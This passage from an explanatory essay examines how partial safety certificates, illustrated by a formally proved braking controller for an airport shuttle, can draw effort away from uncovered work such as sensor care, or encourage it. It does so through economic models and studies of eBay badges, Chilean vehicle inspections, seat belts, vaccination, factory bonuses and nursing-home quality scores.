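where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. This is like a bonus that is strongest near the bar. A company with a valuable certificate at stake will work past the bar to leave a safety margin, and a larger prize justifies a wider margin. A proof checker involves almost no luck, so a proof may draw less effort away from the sensors than a noisy road test with the same bar and prize.

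### What buyers infer from a partial certificate

The certificate may also weaken the company's own reasons for looking after the sensors, because an airport that used to ask for sensor test records may see the certificate and stop asking. Suppose this lowers the company's return on each unit of uncovered work from 1 to 0.8. With the bar at 1, uncovered effort is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 instead of 0.5. Competition between the tasks accounts for the fall from 0.67 to 0.5, and the buyers' response accounts for the further fall to 0.3.

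Buyers can also cause neglect at a company that was already above the bar. If the bar is 0.5 and the return on uncovered work drops to 0.8, the company reduces sensor care from 0.67 to 0.4, even though the regulator has required no extra work. Even if the tasks weren't substitutes (k = 0), sensor care would drop from 1 to 0.8.

Something like this seems to have happened with eBay's Powerseller badge. A senior director at the company told Hui and colleagues that buyers took the badge to mean that eBay endorsed the seller. The program gave larger discounts for higher sales and put less emphasis on service. According to the director, buyers favored Powersellers, who had little incentive to serve them well.

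Buyers can have this effect even if they understand exactly what a certificate covers. In the main model of *Information gathering externalities for a multi-attribute good* (Bar-Isaac, Caruana and Cuñat, 2011), one firm sells a product with two characteristics, a and b, at a fixed price p. Characteristic a is good half the time whatever the firm does, but the firm can invest to raise x, the probability that b is good. Each buyer can pay A to check a or B to check b, but not both. Buyers who check b buy only if it is good, so they are the firm's reason to invest in it. If they make up a share T of all buyers, the firm invests until the marginal cost of raising x equals pT.

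When checking a becomes cheaper, some buyers stop checking b, and the firm invests less in it. Suppose the investment costs x²/4, buyers' preferences are evenly spread, p is 0.6 and B is 0.05. The paper's formulas then imply that cutting A from 0.15 to 0.10 lowers the share of buyers who check b from 65 to 56 percent and the probability that b is good from 77 to 68 percent. Buyers as a group gain slightly because checking is cheaper, but the firm's profit falls by about 4 percent and the combined gain to both sides falls by nearly 3 percent. In other cases buyers lose as well.

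Bar-Isaac and colleagues gave the example of business schools. Rankings made starting salaries and facilities easy to compare, so applicants had less reason to investigate long-term careers, and schools invested in what the rankings measured. Nursing-home report cards may have had a similar effect. The effect comes from a shift in buyers' attention, so the firm's investments don't have to compete with each other, as they do in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. It can happen even if buyers can check both characteristics, because after learning about one they often have less to gain from learning about the other.

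A certificate could also prompt buyers to ask about what it doesn't cover. The braking proof assumes that the sensors report the right gap, so an obvious question for an airport's purchasing staff is whether they do. And if every shuttle on sale has the certificate, buyers can't use the braking rule to choose between shuttles, so they have more reason to compare sensors. If their questions raise the company's return on uncovered work from 1 to 1.2, sensor care at a bar of 1 is 0.7, slightly more than without any certificate. The return has to reach about 1.17 to cancel out the competition between the tasks. Buyers' questions can raise it that far only if the buyers can tell a good answer from a bad one, which may require expertise that a small airport doesn't have.

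### eBay's change from buyer reports to seller inputs

In September 2015 eBay announced new criteria for its Top Rated Seller badge, which it applied from February 2016. The old criteria relied heavily on buyers' reports, which could penalize a seller for a courier's delay. The new ones relied mainly on records of what sellers did. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) studies the change using data on 380,978 sellers in 336 product markets from October 2014 to August 2016.

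| Measure | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Negative or neutral feedback | Counts | Doesn't count |
| One or two stars for matching the description | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Buyer claims | Claims for missing or misdescribed items count | Only unresolved claims count, if eBay finds the seller at fault |
| Cancellations by the seller | Count | Count |
| Shipping | One or two stars for speed count | Lateness in tracking data counts |
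| Limits | 2 percent of transactions | 0.5 percent for claims and cancellations, 5 percent for lateness |

The badge was worth having under both sets of rules. Hui and colleagues matched sales of identical products in the same week and found that badged sellers' prices were about 1.5 percent higher before the change and 1.8 percent higher after it. Badged sellers could also get a 10 percent discount on eBay's commission for qualifying listings.

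Sellers who had fallen short of the new limits improved, while those who had been comfortably within them let their performance slip. To isolate this effect, the study compared sellers whose late-shipment rates had been between 5 and 6 percent, just above the limit, with sellers between 4 and 5 percent. The sellers who had missed the limit improved by 0.46 percentage points relative to the others after the announcement, and by a further 0.31 points once the rules took effect. Both groups already met the limit for claims and cancellations, and the study found no significant difference between them in how that rate changed.

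The sellers who slipped still fit the prediction that an agent above the bar changes nothing. Under the old rules, they had a reason to leave a safety margin, because they could lose the badge after an unlucky run of buyer reports. The new measures were easier to control, so they needed less of a margin. In the same way, a shuttle company that has been working well past the pass mark of a noisy braking test might do less covered work if the regulator accepted a proof instead.

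Hui and colleagues saw no systematic change in the measures that eBay dropped, either in the share of items that buyers reported as misdescribed or missing or in the share of positive feedback. This counts against a large shift of effort, but the test is fairly weak. About 99 percent of feedback was already positive, the data cover only six months under the new rules, and there was no clean control group because the change applied to every seller. Buyers could also still see a seller's overall feedback on each listing, and a misdescribed item could still lead to a claim, so sellers kept much of their reason to care about what the badge no longer covered. That may not be true of a shuttle operator, because passengers have no comparable record of the shuttle's sensor errors.

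Buyers seem to have noticed what the badge measured. In the published version of the study, Hui, Jin and Liu (2025) reported that buyers valued the badge more, and were more likely to return to eBay, in markets where the new records more closely matched buyers' own reports. In an interview for Sifat and Alam's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), the researchers said they had not directly observed where buyers got their information. Buyers may have learned from experience, since they can tell within days, when a parcel arrives, whether the badge was a good guide, whereas an airport may run a shuttle for years before it learns anything from a sensor fault.

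### When a specification makes other safety work cheaper

Proof work can speed up sensor testing because the engineers must state how large a sensor error they allow for. Suppose they allow for 0.5 meters and add that to the braking rule, so the shuttle brakes when the reported gap is below 7.1 meters instead of 6.6. A monitoring program can then check the assumption during the drive. If the radar and the laser sensor are each within 0.5 meters of the truth, their readings can't differ by more than 1 meter, so a larger difference means at least one of them is off by more than 0.5 meters.

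The main argument that proof and other safety work are complements is that a precise specification helps with both. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, argued that writing a precise specification requires considering every case, and that comparing it with the real system exposes questions that a prose description left open. They recommended specifications that a program can use to decide whether observed behavior is allowed, so that developers can generate tests automatically without working out the right answer to each one by hand. *Intent Formalization* (2026) separates the specification from the method of checking it, so developers can use it for tests or for checks on a running system before they attempt a full proof.

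Software projects provide some evidence. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes work on a platform for services that several organizations share. The platform's developers had already tested their code extensively, but they report that they were surprised by how many bugs they first spotted while writing the specification and aligning it with the code.

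*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports the number of bugs found in Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about who may use which data. The team found four bugs while carrying out proofs about a formal model of Cedar. They then ran millions of random inputs through both the model and the production code, looking for disagreements, and tested other properties of the code directly. The tests found 21 more bugs, ten of them by comparison with the model. Those ten are the better evidence that proof work helped the testing. One was in an outside package for reading internet addresses, which the proofs didn't cover.

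Amazon's team chose to do both kinds of work, so Cedar doesn't show what happens when an outside body rewards only the proof. Proof work can also make other checks faster while leaving less time for them. For example, writing the specification may halve the time each sensor test takes, while finishing the proof takes up most of the hours the team would have spent on testing.

Proofs that take less work could weaken both effects. Cost has kept formal specifications out of most of industry, according to *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), and language models are now reducing it. If a proof takes days instead of months, engineers have more time for the sensors. But a company that has an AI system write both the specification and the proof, and reads neither closely, may learn little about its own assumptions. The paper proposes instead that engineers write and review the specification and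 leave the code to the AI.

### Telling the cases apart

The best evidence would come from comparing companies that had to do more covered work to get the certificate with companies that already exceeded its standard. Similar companies in places without the certificate would serve as a control group. If only the companies that had to do more covered work cut back on sensor work, competition between the tasks is the more likely cause. If the companies that already exceeded the standard also cut back, buyers' beliefs or reduced liability are more plausible explanations.

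Timing would also help separate the two effects, because competition for engineers' time should ease after they finish the proof, while buyers may rely on the certificate for as long as it remains valid. Airports' tender documents and inspection requests would show more directly whether buyers ask about sensors more or less often after a shuttle is certified.

Counting the hours spent on sensors could mislead researchers if the specification makes testing faster, because a team might spend 25 hours a week on the sensors instead of 40 and still find more faults. They would also need to measure how well the sensors perform in service, for example by recording how often an independent check finds an error larger than the proof allows.

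## Effort shifting told apart from risk compensation, gaming and leftover defects

Suppose an independent check finds more large sensor errors in the year after the regulator certified the shuttle's braking controller than in the year before. Effort shifting would explain this if management had moved engineers from the sensors to the controller's proof. Or staff may have relaxed because they trusted the proof, even though they spent as much time on the sensors as before. A technician may have altered the earlier year's records to hide errors, or the company may have allowed measurements only in good weather in that earlier year. An old fault in the interface code may also have begun to matter when the shuttle moved to a busier route.

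The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Hiring another engineer would help a team that is short of time, but it wouldn't stop anyone from forging a record.

| Explanation | Cause | Observable sign | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort shifting | A reward for one task draws time or money away from another | Uncovered work falls most where the certificate demanded the most extra covered work | Management moves the sensor engineer to the proof for three months |
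| Risk compensation | A safety measure makes care seem less necessary | Care falls even among staff who have as much time as before and no stake in the reward | A remote supervisor watches less closely after hearing about the braking proof |
| Falsifying the measure | Someone who gains from a good result can change the record | Results improve but the thing measured doesn't, or readings cluster just inside the limit | A technician records worn brakes as sound |
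| Selecting easy cases | Someone who gains from a good result can choose what to measure | The average improves, but the same vehicle on the same route does no better | The company tests its sensors only on dry days |
| Leftover defect | Nobody had found or fixed the fault, and nobody would have done so without the certificate either | The fault is older than the certification project, or just as common in uncertified shuttles | The interface code has mixed up two time stamps since the prototype |

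People often use "gaming" to mean both falsifying records and selecting easy cases, but selection can leave every record accurate. A nursing home, for example, could improve its average results by turning away frail applicants, without misreporting anything about its residents.

Several of these can happen together. If the proof takes up most of the engineers' time, they may fill in the sensor log without doing the tests, so that effort shifting leads to falsification. Leftover defects are also hard to separate from effort shifting. The version history may show that a fault in the interface code is older than the certification project, but a shift of effort may still explain why nobody found it. Bugs in the unproved parts of verified software are therefore weak evidence of effort shifting unless researchers can compare them with bugs in similar software that nobody tried to verify.

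### Falsified inspections in Chile

Researchers can sometimes detect falsified results without catching anyone falsifying them. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, did so with vehicle inspections in Chile. Private stations there test cars' emissions and check their brakes, steering and lights. The transport ministry decides how many firms can operate in each area and caps their fees, and drivers may go to any station. Many drivers care more about passing the emissions test than about how much their cars pollute, so a lenient station can attract customers.

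A firm with no competitors already has all the customers and gains nothing by being lenient, but a firm with a rival can attract customers that way. In the paper's model, drivers weigh an easy pass against a longer queue. For example, the model allows a fee of 1 per car and expected penalties of 0.2 per car for a lenient station. With these values, two honest stations split the customers equally and earn 0.5 each. If one becomes lenient, it attracts two-thirds of the customers and earns 0.53, while the honest one earns 0.33. If both are lenient, they split the customers equally again and earn 0.4 each. Each station therefore earns more by being lenient whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both were honest than if both were lenient.

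Between 2015 and 2024 the ministry let additional firms into 13 local markets. Barahona and colleagues used over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. They compared results for the same car at the same station before and after a competitor arrived, and used markets with no new competitor as controls. The probability of passing the smog check rose by about 5 percentage points, from about 90 percent, so stations rejected about half as many cars as before. Pass rates for the safety check rose by a similar amount, and the overall pass rate rose by nearly 10 points. Most of the increase came when a market went from one firm to two.

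Comparing each car with itself matters because stations that merely attracted cleaner cars would have had better average results, but the results for a given car would not have improved. Better maintenance by drivers is also an unlikely explanation, since fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 percent in markets with a new competitor. This estimate is less certain than the one for pass rates, because it relies on only seven markets and the effect faded after two years. Von Dessauer had also found that many Chilean smog readings were close to zero or just below the legal limit, which is a common sign of manipulation.

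The evidence is less clear about what happened inside the stations. Inspections became 26 percent (about six and a half minutes) shorter. Inspectors may have become more efficient or looked less carefully. A careless inspector who misses a fault and a dishonest one who ignores it both pass the car, so pass rates can't be used to distinguish carelessness from dishonesty. The estimated rise in pass rates also becomes smaller and noisier without a separate time trend for each station.

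A shuttle company would find it harder to falsify the result of a proof check, because anyone with the proof can rerun the checker. But the company could still install a different version of the controller from the one it proved. Records of brake wear and sensor tests are probably about as easy to falsify as a smog reading, so a regulator who starts rewarding them may get better records without better sensors.

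The inspection stations were also passing more cars with safety faults, yet Barahona and colleagues found no systematic effect on accidents. They suggest that drivers may learn about a fault even if the car passes, and then repair it later or drive more carefully. Accidents have many other causes, which could hide a small effect. But the contrast with pollution makes sense if people take more care over dangers to themselves, since bad brakes can kill the driver, while other people breathe most of the exhaust.

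### Seat belts and medicine bottles

Risk compensation doesn't require a principal who rewards anything. In the best-known example, a driver who puts on a seat belt has less to fear from a crash and so drives faster. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that safety rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. Peltzman and Strong's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* describes how the idea arose. Peltzman had asked a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without seat belts, and the assistant compared the estimate with the actual rate and couldn't find any benefit.

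According to Peltzman's analysis, car safety rules saved people inside cars but led to more deaths among people outside them. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no sign that drivers had offset the rules' benefits. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the direct protection from the safety devices was much larger.

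According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests have found some offsetting but used aggregate data. National death rates can't show whether the drivers who gained the most protection were the ones who became less careful. The evidence makes it unlikely that drivers undo the whole benefit of a safety device, but a smaller response is quite plausible. If the shuttle's staff respond in the same way, they will undo part of the safety that the proof provides.

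In 1984 the economist Kip Viscusi described a broader form of risk compensation, the "lulling effect". The U.S. Food and Drug Administration had required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs in 1972. Parents might leave the caps off because they were hard to open, or leave the bottles within reach because they were supposedly childproof. Viscusi found no significant effect on aspirin poisonings and an upward shift in the trend for painkiller poisonings. He thought the likely reason was that parents had become less cautious about medicines in general, including those without the new caps.

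This resembles the feared effect of partial safety certificates, because a measure that protects against one danger seems to reduce care over others. But the parents weren't short of time, and they weren't paid to buy aspirin with a special cap. If the shuttle's maintenance crew became less careful for the same reason as the parents, changing the rewards for the proof might make little difference.

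The staff of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) judged the caps more favorably. In *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, they estimated that child-resistant packaging for aspirin and prescription medicines had saved about 700 children's lives since the early 1970s, after allowing for the general decline in accidental deaths among children and for changes in how much medicine people used. The two findings are partly compatible, since the CPSC counted deaths from products with the packaging, while Viscusi also looked at poisonings from products without it. Caps could save lives even if parents became more careless with other bottles.

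### How dangers combine

Is it sensible to take less care once one danger is gone? To separate this question from the problem of badly designed rewards, suppose the shuttle's owner bears the whole loss from any accident. Let p1 be the probability that the braking controller makes a fatal mistake during some period, and p2 the probability that another part fails. Assume the two events are independent.

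If either failure is enough to cause the accident, the probability of a loss is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

If the accident happens only when both fail, it is

p1·p2.

Suppose the proof cuts p1 from 0.1 to 0.001, and the owner can also pay to halve p2, from 0.1 to 0.05. These probabilities are far too high for a real shuttle, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. The table gives the value of halving p2 as a fraction of the loss from an accident.

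| Probability that the controller fails | Either failure causes the accident | Both must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.04995 | 0.00005 |

When either failure alone causes the accident, care for the other part makes a difference only if the controller works, so a better controller makes that care more valuable, here by 11 percent. When both must fail, the other part is a backup and matters only if the controller fails. The proof has made controller failures a hundred times rarer, so care for the backup is worth a hundredth as much.

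The two effects differ greatly in size. If the controller's failure probability had started at 0.001 and fallen to 0.00001, care for the other part would have become only about 0.1 percent more valuable when either failure alone causes the accident. A backup would still have lost 99 percent of its value. Proof of an already reliable controller therefore gives the owner hardly any extra reason to look after the other parts, but a strong reason to put less into backups.

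Suppose that each further halving of p2 costs the same amount, and that this cost makes 0.05 the best choice of p2 while p1 is 0.1. If either failure causes the accident, cutting p1 to 0.001 leads the owner to lower p2 slightly, to about 0.045. If the accident requires both failures, the same cut leads the owner to stop spending on the backup, and p2 goes back up to 0.1. The probability of an accident still drops from 0.005 to 0.0001. An outsider who looked only at the backup would see neglect, although the owner has made a reasonable saving and the passengers are much safer.

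### Sensors and supervisors

A fault in the sensors, the interface code or the brakes can cause a collision no matter how well the controller works. An owner who bears the whole loss should therefore take at least as much care of these parts after the proof as before.

A remote supervisor who can stop the shuttle is a backup, and a safer controller makes the supervisor less valuable. But the supervisor also backs up the sensors. If p2 is now the probability that the sensors fail and p3 the probability that the supervisor misses the problem, the probability of an accident is

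[1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)]·p3.

With all three probabilities at 0.1, halving p3 is worth 0.0095 of the loss. After the proof cuts p1 to 0.001, it is worth 0.0050. The supervisors have lost a little under half their value, compared with 99 percent for a backup for the controller alone. An owner who dismissed the supervisors because of the proof would overlook the sensor faults they could still catch.

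The formula also assumes that the supervisor's mistakes are independent of the sensors'. If the supervisor watches the road through the shuttle's own cameras, a dirty lens can cause errors by both the software and the supervisor. The chance that both fail is then higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities, so the supervisor is a weaker backup than the formula implies.

The owner can also make a worse mistake by treating the proof as a backup for bad sensor data. Suppose the staff know that the controller fails with probability 0.001 and the sensors with probability 0.1. If they assume that the controller will catch the sensors' errors, they will put the risk of an accident at 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. But the controller can't correct a wrongly reported gap, so the true risk, leaving supervision aside, is 1 − 0.999 × 0.9 = 0.1009, about a thousand times higher.

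The staff will make an equally large mistake about repairs. They will value halving the sensors' failure probability at 0.00005 of the loss, when it is really worth 0.04995. Because of this mistake, they would turn down almost any sensor repair, even if they bore the whole cost of an accident. Unlike the braking proof alone, a monitoring program that stopped the shuttle when its sensors disagreed would be a real backup for many sensor faults.

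The examples of risk compensation fit the same pattern. A seat belt is a backup for careful driving, since the driver usually gets hurt only if the car crashes and the belt doesn't prevent the injury. A driver who goes a little faster with a belt on may be making a reasonable choice, at least from a selfish point of view. The belt doesn't protect pedestrians, and the driver doesn't bear their injuries. Likewise, a child-resistant cap is a backup for keeping that bottle out of reach. It doesn't keep a child from opening the bottle next to it, so a parent who becomes careless with both is making much the same mistake as the shuttle's staff.

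### Evidence from vaccination

Public health offers some evidence for the case in which either danger is enough to cause the loss. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argued that a program against one disease can also reduce deaths from others. An earlier version, Dow, Philipson and colleagues' *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (1997), explained that people have little reason to protect themselves against one cause of death if another is likely to kill them first. Once a public program removes the more immediate danger, they have more reason to guard against the rest.

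Dow and colleagues tested this with tetanus vaccination during pregnancy, which protects the newborn. *The Production of Child Health in Kenya* (Mwabu, 2008) describes their study and a similar one on Kenyan data. Dow and colleagues used health surveys from Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe, with repeated observations on the same mothers, to estimate how vaccination affected the probability of a particular birth weight. The vaccine has no direct effect on birth weight, so if mothers had changed nothing else, vaccinated and unvaccinated mothers should have had babies of similar weights.

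They found that tetanus vaccination had a strong positive effect on birth weight. Their explanation was that a vaccinated mother could expect her baby to be more likely to survive, so she had more reason to invest in prenatal care. This is the opposite of the lulling effect, because protection against one danger seems to have led mothers to take more care over others.

The main weakness of this evidence is that a vaccination usually involves contact with a health service. A nurse who gives the injection may also advise the mother about food or notice another illness. Birth weight could then rise even if the mother never thought about the baby's chances of surviving tetanus. Observing the same mother more than once helps remove the effect of lasting differences between mothers, such as education, but not of changes between pregnancies, such as a better clinic opening nearby.

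Mwabu's Kenyan study also found that vaccinated mothers had heavier babies, but it couldn't test the explanation. Only 54 percent of the about 7,500 children in the sample had a recorded birth weight, mostly because many of the others were born at home. Mwabu corrected statistically for the missing records and assumed that vaccination and prenatal care reinforce each other. A referee objected that it was inconsistent to say that vaccination had no direct effect on birth weight and then estimate a positive one. Mwabu replied that the estimate reflected prenatal care that the data didn't record. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the study inferred the extra care from babies' weights instead of observing it.

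Ajakaiye and Mwabu (2007) concluded in *The Demand for Reproductive Health Services* that vaccination may never lead mothers to the other kinds of care if they don't know what care is essential during pregnancy. Similarly, at the shuttle company, a proof can make sensor care more valuable without anyone on the maintenance crew realizing it, especially if the crew never sees the proof's assumptions.

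*A Theory of Health Investment Under Competing Mortality Risks* (Chang, 2002) questioned part of the theory. People face probabilities of dying from each cause. If two causes of death have constant yearly rates λ1 and λ2, life expectancy is 1/(λ1 + λ2), so lowering either rate always increases it. If people instead knew exactly when each cause would kill them, only the earliest date would matter. Someone due to die of one disease at 50 would gain nothing by postponing another from 60 to 70.

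The two precautions still reinforce each other under Chang's formula. With both rates at 0.1 a year, life expectancy is 5 years, and halving λ2 adds 1.7 years. If λ1 first falls to 0.001, halving λ2 adds 9.7 years. This change is much bigger than the 11 percent in the shuttle example because the formula counts all the future years gained, while the shuttle example covers a single fixed period. A company that would have to close after its first fatal accident might reasonably think in terms of years too, and a good braking proof would then give it a stronger reason to improve bad sensors.

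Chang's other objection was that precautions cost money. People who spend more on every kind of prevention have less left to enjoy the extra years. Chang showed that different kinds of preventive care reliably increase together if they reinforce each other strongly enough to outweigh such effects. Otherwise, some can become substitutes. For a shuttle company with a tight budget, the proof could make sensor care more valuable but leave less money for it.

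### When neglect requires a distorted reward

Even a company that bears the whole loss from accidents can have good reason to cut remote supervision, because a reliable controller makes a backup less valuable. Fewer supervisors after certification would therefore be poor evidence that the certificate had distorted the company's priorities. Regulators would need to know whether the company had cut supervision by more than the remaining sensor faults justified.

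But a company that bears the whole loss and understands the proof has slightly more reason than before to look after the sensors, interface code and maintenance. This holds even if the company bears only a share s of the loss. Halving the sensors' failure probability is then worth s(1 − p1) × 0.05 of the loss, which rises by 11 percent when p1 falls from 0.1 to 0.001, whatever s is. The company may neglect its sensors before and after the proof, but the proof alone gives it no reason to neglect them more.

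A well-informed company would take less care of these parts only if something else changed. Winning the certificate may take engineers or money away from the sensors, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The certificate may also lower s, for example by protecting the company from lawsuits or reassuring its customers. In the example, a fall in s of more than about 10 percent would outweigh the extra value the proof gives to sensor care. If p1 had been only 0.001 to begin with, a fall of about 0.1 percent would be enough. Both explanations depend on what the company gains from the certificate.

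Staff who mistake the proof for a backup can neglect the sensors even without any such reward. Their employer could correct the mistake by teaching them what the proof assumes about the sensors. But this teaching would do little to change the behavior of an engineer who already understood the assumptions and whose promotion depended on finishing the next proof.

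## What happens to unmeasured quality when measured quality is rewarded

Effort shifting is hard to study because it mostly affects work that nobody measures. To find out whether a bonus for proofs harms sensor care, researchers need their own measure of sensor care. Ideally the engineers wouldn't know about this measure, because people who think their work is being checked may act as if it were rewarded.

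### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, measured the quality of each worker's output in five electronics and clock factories in Fujian, China. The workers packed products such as alarm devices and wall clocks, or did simple assembly. Managers counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5 percent of the products and kept no record of who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it.

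The experiment involved 126 workers in nine sessions between 2009 and 2012, each lasting about three days. After a baseline round, half the workers in each session received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24 percent above normal output. The others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups swapped for the last round, so Hong and colleagues could compare each worker's output with and without the bonus. The bonus was generous, at about 40 percent of base pay.

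Compared with encouragement alone, it raised hourly output by 16 percent and the defect rate by 72 percent.

The second figure is less certain because it depends on how the analysis handled hours without defects, which made up about a quarter of the 2,272 hourly records. The analysis used logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, Hong and colleagues added one ten-millionth to every rate. This makes the difference between no defects and a 1 percent defect rate enormous on the logarithmic scale. If six in every hundred hourly records changed by that much, they would produce nearly the whole effect. The simple averages changed less. Workers made 0.9 percent of the possible defects in the baseline round, 1.2 percent after the encouraging letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus, and the difference between the last two is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06). Hong and colleagues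 report that the effect has the same direction with other adjustments and with rates analyzed without logarithms. The bonus therefore probably harmed quality, but by an uncertain amount.

The factories may still have gained from the exchange. Suppose each unit can have only one defect and a worker makes 100 units an hour without the bonus. At the average rates, about 98.8 are good and 1.2 are bad. With the bonus, the worker makes 116.2 units, 114.3 good and 1.9 bad. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the factory loses only if the harm from a bad unit is more than roughly 24 times the benefit from a good one. Harm that large is unlikely from a defective wall clock but quite plausible from a missed sensor fault in a shuttle.

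The encouraging letter raised output by about 9 percent over the baseline, and Hong and colleagues found no significant rise in defects when they compared each worker's own results over time. Workers seem to have cut corners only when they earned more by doing so.

The bonus's effects also varied widely between factories. In three of them, workers earned a fixed hourly wage, and the bonus raised their output by 29 percent. In the other two, workers already earned a piece rate (a payment for each unit), and output rose by only 3.7 percent. In the published version of the study, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) reported a statistically significant loss of quality only among fixed-wage workers.

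This doesn't show that piece-rate workers protect quality. They hardly responded to the bonus, so they had little effort to shift. Among the fixed-wage workers, each extra 1 percent of output came with about 2.2 percent more defects. If the piece-rate workers had traded quality for speed at the same rate, their defect rate would have risen by about 8 percent, for example from 1.2 to 1.3 percent, which the experiment could easily have missed. They may also have been trading quality for speed long before the experiment, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts for anyone who earns a piece rate. The researchers randomized the bonus but not the basic pay, so the two groups of factories may also have differed in other ways.

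The experiment is good evidence that workers shift their effort when a reward is strong and nobody seems to be checking the work. It is weaker evidence about engineers, because the workers' tasks took little training and each worker had the bonus for about a day.

### Teachers, doctors and journal referees

Most other studies of performance pay have found smaller losses of quality, or none. Hong and colleagues reviewed several, including two experiments on performance pay for teachers, the subject of the dispute with which Holmstrom and Milgrom began. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer ran one in Kenya, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman ran the other in India. In both countries, pupils did better on the outcomes that earned teachers money and no worse on the unrewarded ones that the researchers measured.

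These results count against the strongest fears about paying for test scores. They are weaker evidence on whether pupils learned more overall, because unrewarded outcomes can stay flat while only scores on the rewarded exams improve. The researchers could also study only the unrewarded outcomes they could measure, and creative thinking, which opponents of such pay worried about, is among the hardest to measure.

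Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal studied performance pay for medical care in California and found no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded aspects of care. If doctors didn't do more of the rewarded work, they had no reason to do less of the rest. The study therefore barely tests effort shifting, although it is sometimes listed as evidence against it.

Hong and colleagues suggested that the main difference is whether the principal can see the unrewarded work. In many of the earlier studies, the principal could see quality even though the contract didn't pay for it, and the two sides expected to keep working together. For example, a teacher whose pupils write badly may be less likely to get the next promotion. In a study by Lazear, workers who installed car windshields earned a piece rate but had to redo defective installations at their own cost, so their pay still depended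 on quality.

The best support for this explanation comes from Chetty, Saez and Sandor's study of referees for an economics journal. When the journal paid referees to meet a deadline, they sent in their reports much sooner. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, didn't get worse, but their comments to the papers' authors, who didn't know them, became slightly shorter. In another experiment, Hossain and List offered bonuses for output in one of the Fujian factories, on tasks where managers could observe the quality of the work, and found no loss of quality. The same factory therefore produced both results, though on different tasks.

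This suggests that rewarding a shuttle company for its braking proof is less dangerous if someone outside the maintenance depot would notice the sensors getting worse. An airport could notice if it can see the sensors' error records, even if nobody pays the company for good records.

### Nursing homes that had to publish some of their scores

A certificate usually rewards a whole organization, which can move staff and money between tasks as well as effort. American nursing homes provide some of the best evidence on how organizations respond to a partial measure of quality. In 2002 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees nursing homes, began publishing comparable scores for selected aspects of care, such as the share of residents who were confined to bed or needed help with daily activities.

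Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes' published scores improved while unpublished aspects of quality got worse. Demand also became sensitive to changes in the scores, so a home could win customers by improving them. Lu found no evidence that homes put fewer resources into quality, which makes a general decline in care less likely. If homes had relaxed once their scores looked good, they would probably have spent less on care. They seem instead to have spent about as much as before but divided it differently.

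The agency introduced the scores in six pilot states in April 2002 and in the rest of the country that November, which helps separate their effect from other changes. A companion study by Lu, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, compared changes in homes in the pilot states with changes elsewhere over the same months. Suppose inspectors found an average of six faults per home in both groups before April, and afterward seven in the pilot states and five and a half elsewhere. The estimated effect would be one and a half extra faults per home, because without the scores the average in the pilot states would probably have fallen to five and a half too.

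Lu used inspections of 5,434 homes between January and September 2002. Inspectors visit each home about once a year, check roughly 190 aspects of quality, and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard. Lu treated the timing of visits as random, so homes inspected before April could serve as a pre-policy comparison group. The "unreported" aspects of quality were already public through these citations, but they were harder for families to look up and compare than the new scores.

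| Measure | Change in the pilot states relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Residents with bladder or bowel problems | Down by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.6 percent |
| Residents confined to bed | Significantly down |
| Help with daily activities, moving from place to place, depression | No significant change |
| Citations of all kinds | Up by 1.2 per inspection |
| Unreported aspects of medical and personal care | Almost no change |
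| Quality of life and administration | Significantly more citations |

Not all the published scores improved, which makes sense if homes compare the costs and benefits of improving each one. Even excellent nurses can't help some residents dress themselves again, so a home gains little by trying.

Lu attributes the contrast between the two kinds of unreported quality to how much each had in common with the care that the published scores measured. Some unreported care had a lot in common with it. A nurse who gets a resident out of bed may notice other problems, and this could have offset the time that the extra work took from other care. Residents' quality of life and the home's administration had less in common with the measured care and mostly competed with it for staff. In the terms of the 1991 model, the first kind of work was partly a complement in cost and the second a substitute. This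 explanation is reasonable, but Lu inferred it from the results, and an independent record of how nurses spent their time would test it better.

The new scores drew public attention to nursing homes, which may also have made inspectors in the pilot states stricter. Stricter inspectors would probably have issued more citations for poor care too, but those barely changed. A real improvement in care could, however, have hidden the extra strictness. There were only six pilot states, and the comparison covers less than six months under the policy, so an unrelated change in two or three states could distort the estimates. The design is supported by the fact that citations followed parallel trends in the two groups before April. Lu also found no significant change in how healthy residents were, so homes are unlikely to have improved their scores by turning away frail applicants.

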